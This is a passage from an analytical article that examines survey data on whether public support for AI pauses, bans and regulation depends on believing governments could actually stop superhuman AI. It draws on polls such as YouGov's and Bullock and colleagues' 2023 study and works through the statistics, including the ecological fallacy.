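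These people could have expected the pause to work and superhuman AI to follow it, because the pause was to last only until developers proved the technology safe.

The same totals can't show whether people who expect superhuman AI are more or less likely than others to want a pause. The true overlap could be anywhere from 31% to 64%, and the direction of the link depends on where it falls:

| Want a pause and expect superhuman AI | Support for a pause among those who expect superhuman AI | Support for a pause among everyone else |
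|---|---|---|
| 31% of the sample | 46% | 100% |
| 43% of the sample | 64% | 64% |
| 64% of the sample | 96% | 0% |

The first and last rows are extreme, but even moderate overlaps of 38% and 48% would lead to opposite conclusions. Bryson Gillette could settle this by publishing the share of each group who wanted a pause. Those figures would still only link support to expecting prevention, not to belief in a halt.

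YouGov's spring survey has the same limitation. In it, 54% thought AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so, and 75% wanted more regulation. At least 29% of the sample must therefore have held both views. That is just over half of the first group, and any number of the rest could also have wanted more regulation.

Totals are more useful for testing the strict version of the first hypothesis, that nobody supports a policy without thinking it will work. In YouGov's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, only 26% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI effectively. The figure for support comes from a separate survey, but unless opinion differed greatly between the two, about two-thirds of those who want more regulation lack that confidence. Most supporters therefore don't seem to need much confidence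 that the government will regulate AI well.

### A ban that people expected to fail

A 2023 poll in Britain offers a closer test, because Public First asked the same people about a ban and whether it could be enforced. In that poll, 41% wanted to ban children from using AI for homework, and 61% thought it would be impossible to stop them.

The minimum overlap of two percentage points is within the margin of error. But if people supported a ban only when they thought it could work, all of the 39% who did not agree that stopping children was impossible would have to want a ban, including those with no opinion. If only half of them did, about 21% of the sample would have wanted a ban they thought was impossible to enforce.

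There are sensible reasons to support such a ban. Children would learn from it what adults expect of them, and some would obey even if nobody could check. Teachers could also punish those they caught breaking it. A ban on superhuman AI could similarly discourage investors and respectable companies even if it never stopped a secret laboratory, though stopping most developers might not be enough to prevent superhuman AI.

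In the same survey, 63% supported a ban in exams, much more than supported the homework ban, but only 35% wanted a ban in classrooms. What people thought the work was for probably mattered more than whether a ban could be enforced. An exam is meant to measure what a pupil can do alone, while a lesson can include learning to use a tool. Support for the exam ban could be higher than for the homework ban because invigilators can enforce it, but that doesn't explain the classroom result, since a teacher can watch a classroom more easily than a child's bedroom.

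None of this shows whether people who thought a homework ban impossible were less likely to want one. The share of that group who supported a ban could be anywhere from 3% to 67%. The homework example suggests that some people support a ban they expect to fail, but expecting failure could still discourage many others.

### Groups that expect prevention and groups that want rules

The Future of Life Institute's survey offers some indirect evidence because Bryson Gillette reports results by knowledge of AI. People who scored high on the test of knowledge about AI's current abilities were the least likely to expect superhuman AI to be prevented, at 15%, compared with 31% of low scorers. They were also more likely to support strong regulation, which at first sight fits the second hypothesis.

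The pattern is the same for self-rated knowledge. Of the people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 36% expected prevention and 46% supported unrestricted development. Among low scorers on the test, 39% supported unrestricted development. Both groups were unusually likely to expect prevention and unusually open to letting companies develop AI without restrictions.

One possible reason is that people who see AI as powerful both expect it to advance and fear the results. Among high scorers, 79% considered human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. Careless answering could also produce the pattern, because random clicks inflate minority answers, which included both "prevented" and support for unrestricted development.

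The pattern is less clear for a pause. An immediate pause was among the three most popular approaches for low scorers but not for high scorers. It was also in the top three for households with incomes below $50,000, where 25% expected prevention, but not for those above $100,000, where 18% did. These results support the first hypothesis only weakly, because a ranking shows which policies a group liked best, not how many people liked each one. High scorers could have supported a pause in greater numbers than low scorers and still preferred three other policies.

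Even a clear pattern between groups may not hold between individuals. The sociologist William Robinson gave an example from the 1930 US census in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). States with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, yet immigrants were less likely to be able to read than people born in the US. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where literacy was already high.

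The example below shows how the same thing could happen with AI. It compares 100 high scorers with 100 low scorers. The shares expecting prevention come from the real survey, and the other figures are invented.

| | Number of people | Want strong regulation |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers who expect prevention | 15 | 14 (93%) |
| Other high scorers | 85 | 68 (80%) |
| Low scorers who expect prevention | 31 | 20 (65%) |
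| Other low scorers | 69 | 35 (51%) |

Among all 200 people, 74% of those who expect prevention want regulation, compared with 67% of the others. People who expect prevention are also more likely to want regulation within each group. The group totals alone would suggest the opposite, because high scorers expect prevention less often than the other group but want regulation more often (82% compared with 55%).

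### What predicts support person by person

Avoiding this problem requires data on both the beliefs and the policy preferences of the same people. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed such data in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, using an online survey of 1,099 US adults conducted between May and July 2023. They use "digital minds" to mean AI systems such as those behind chatbots. The respondents came from commercial survey panels and resembled the population in age, sex, race, education, income and region.

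The researchers measured support for slowing AI down and support for bans, both on scales from 1 to 7. The first measure averaged answers about public campaigns and government regulation. The second averaged support for three proposals: a ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, a global ban on data centres big enough to train such systems, and a global ban on developing sentience in AI. Average support was 4.79 for slowing down and 4.71 for bans, both somewhat above the midpoint of 4.

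This analysis includes no survey question on whether governments could stop AI from surpassing humans, but two questions come close. In one, respondents said how far they agreed that governments have the power to enforce regulations on AI development effectively. In the other, they answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" to whether governments have the power to regulate AI development at all.

Bullock and colleagues scored "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7, and report a mean of 4.84 and a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary, of 2.47. These figures imply that about 52% said yes, 24% said no and 24% weren't sure. Anyone who thinks governments could stop AI should probably also think they have the power to regulate it, so the 52% may be a rough ceiling on belief in a halt among Americans in 2023. It is only rough because some people may think governments lack the power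 now but could gain it through a treaty.

In their main analysis, Bullock and colleagues averaged these two questions with a third, about how much people trusted governments as part of the AI system, and called the result trust in government. They then used regression, which estimates how strongly each factor goes with support when the others are held constant. The table shows how many standard deviations support changed, on average, for each standard deviation increase in a factor.

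| Factor | Support for slowing AI down | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk from AI | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in government, including its power to regulate | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (could be chance) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.18 | −0.16 |

People who trusted government more supported both policies more, as the first hypothesis predicts, but perceived risk mattered far more. Demographics and exposure to AI explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in support. Adding the three kinds of trust raised this to between 20% and 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

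The researchers repeated the analysis with only the third question, about trust itself. The figure for government fell to 0.08 for both policies, which suggests that beliefs about governments' power account for some of the original link. Part of the drop may also come from using a single answer, which is usually a less reliable measure than an average of three.

The simple correlations, which don't hold other factors equal, help separate belief in governments' power from trust in governments. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship. Trust in governments correlated at −0.28 with support for slowing AI down, so people who trusted governments more wanted a slowdown less. They also tended to trust AI companies and AI technology, which probably explains much of this. The average of all three questions correlated at only −0.05 with that support, so including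 the two questions about power must have raised the figure.

Their combined correlation can be worked out from the published figures. Three times the average, minus the trust answer, leaves the two power answers added together. Their correlation with support for slowing AI down is

(3 × 1.56 × (−0.05) − 1.77 × (−0.28)) ÷ 3.80 = 0.07,

where 1.56 is the standard deviation of the average, 1.77 that of the trust answer and 3.80 that of the two power answers added together. The same calculation for bans gives 0.08.

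People who thought governments had the power to regulate AI were therefore slightly more likely to support slowing it down or banning advanced forms of it. The margin of error on each correlation is about ±0.06, so the true values could be close to zero. A habit of agreeing with statements could also produce a weak correlation. These results slightly support the first hypothesis and suggest that a strong version of the second is wrong, at least for beliefs about the power to regulate.

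Even a stronger correlation would not show that beliefs about what governments can do affect support for regulation, because people who want a ban may persuade themselves that governments could enforce it. Bullock and colleagues note that their data can't be used to test cause and effect, and they caution against reading too much into their measure of trust in government. A pollster could test the effect by giving a random half of respondents a convincing explanation of how governments might restrict the supply of chips, then asking all respondents whether they support a ban.

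Other research also suggests that perceived risk matters. In the spring survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 83% of people who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive effect. The second group had only 84 people, but the 40-point gap is too large to be chance, with a margin of error of about ±15 points after weighting. Bullock and colleagues also describe a study in Singapore by Pande and Taeihagh (2024) that linked acceptance of autonomous systems to perceived risk and to trust in the government's ability to regulate them.

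Worry about AI could hide a link between belief in a halt and support for regulation. Suppose worried people are more likely both to want rules and to think AI is already out of control. People who doubt that governments could stop AI would then support regulation more than others do, even if the doubt itself reduced their support. To separate the two effects, a pollster would have to ask the same people how dangerous they think AI is, whether governments could stop it from surpassing humans and which policies they support.
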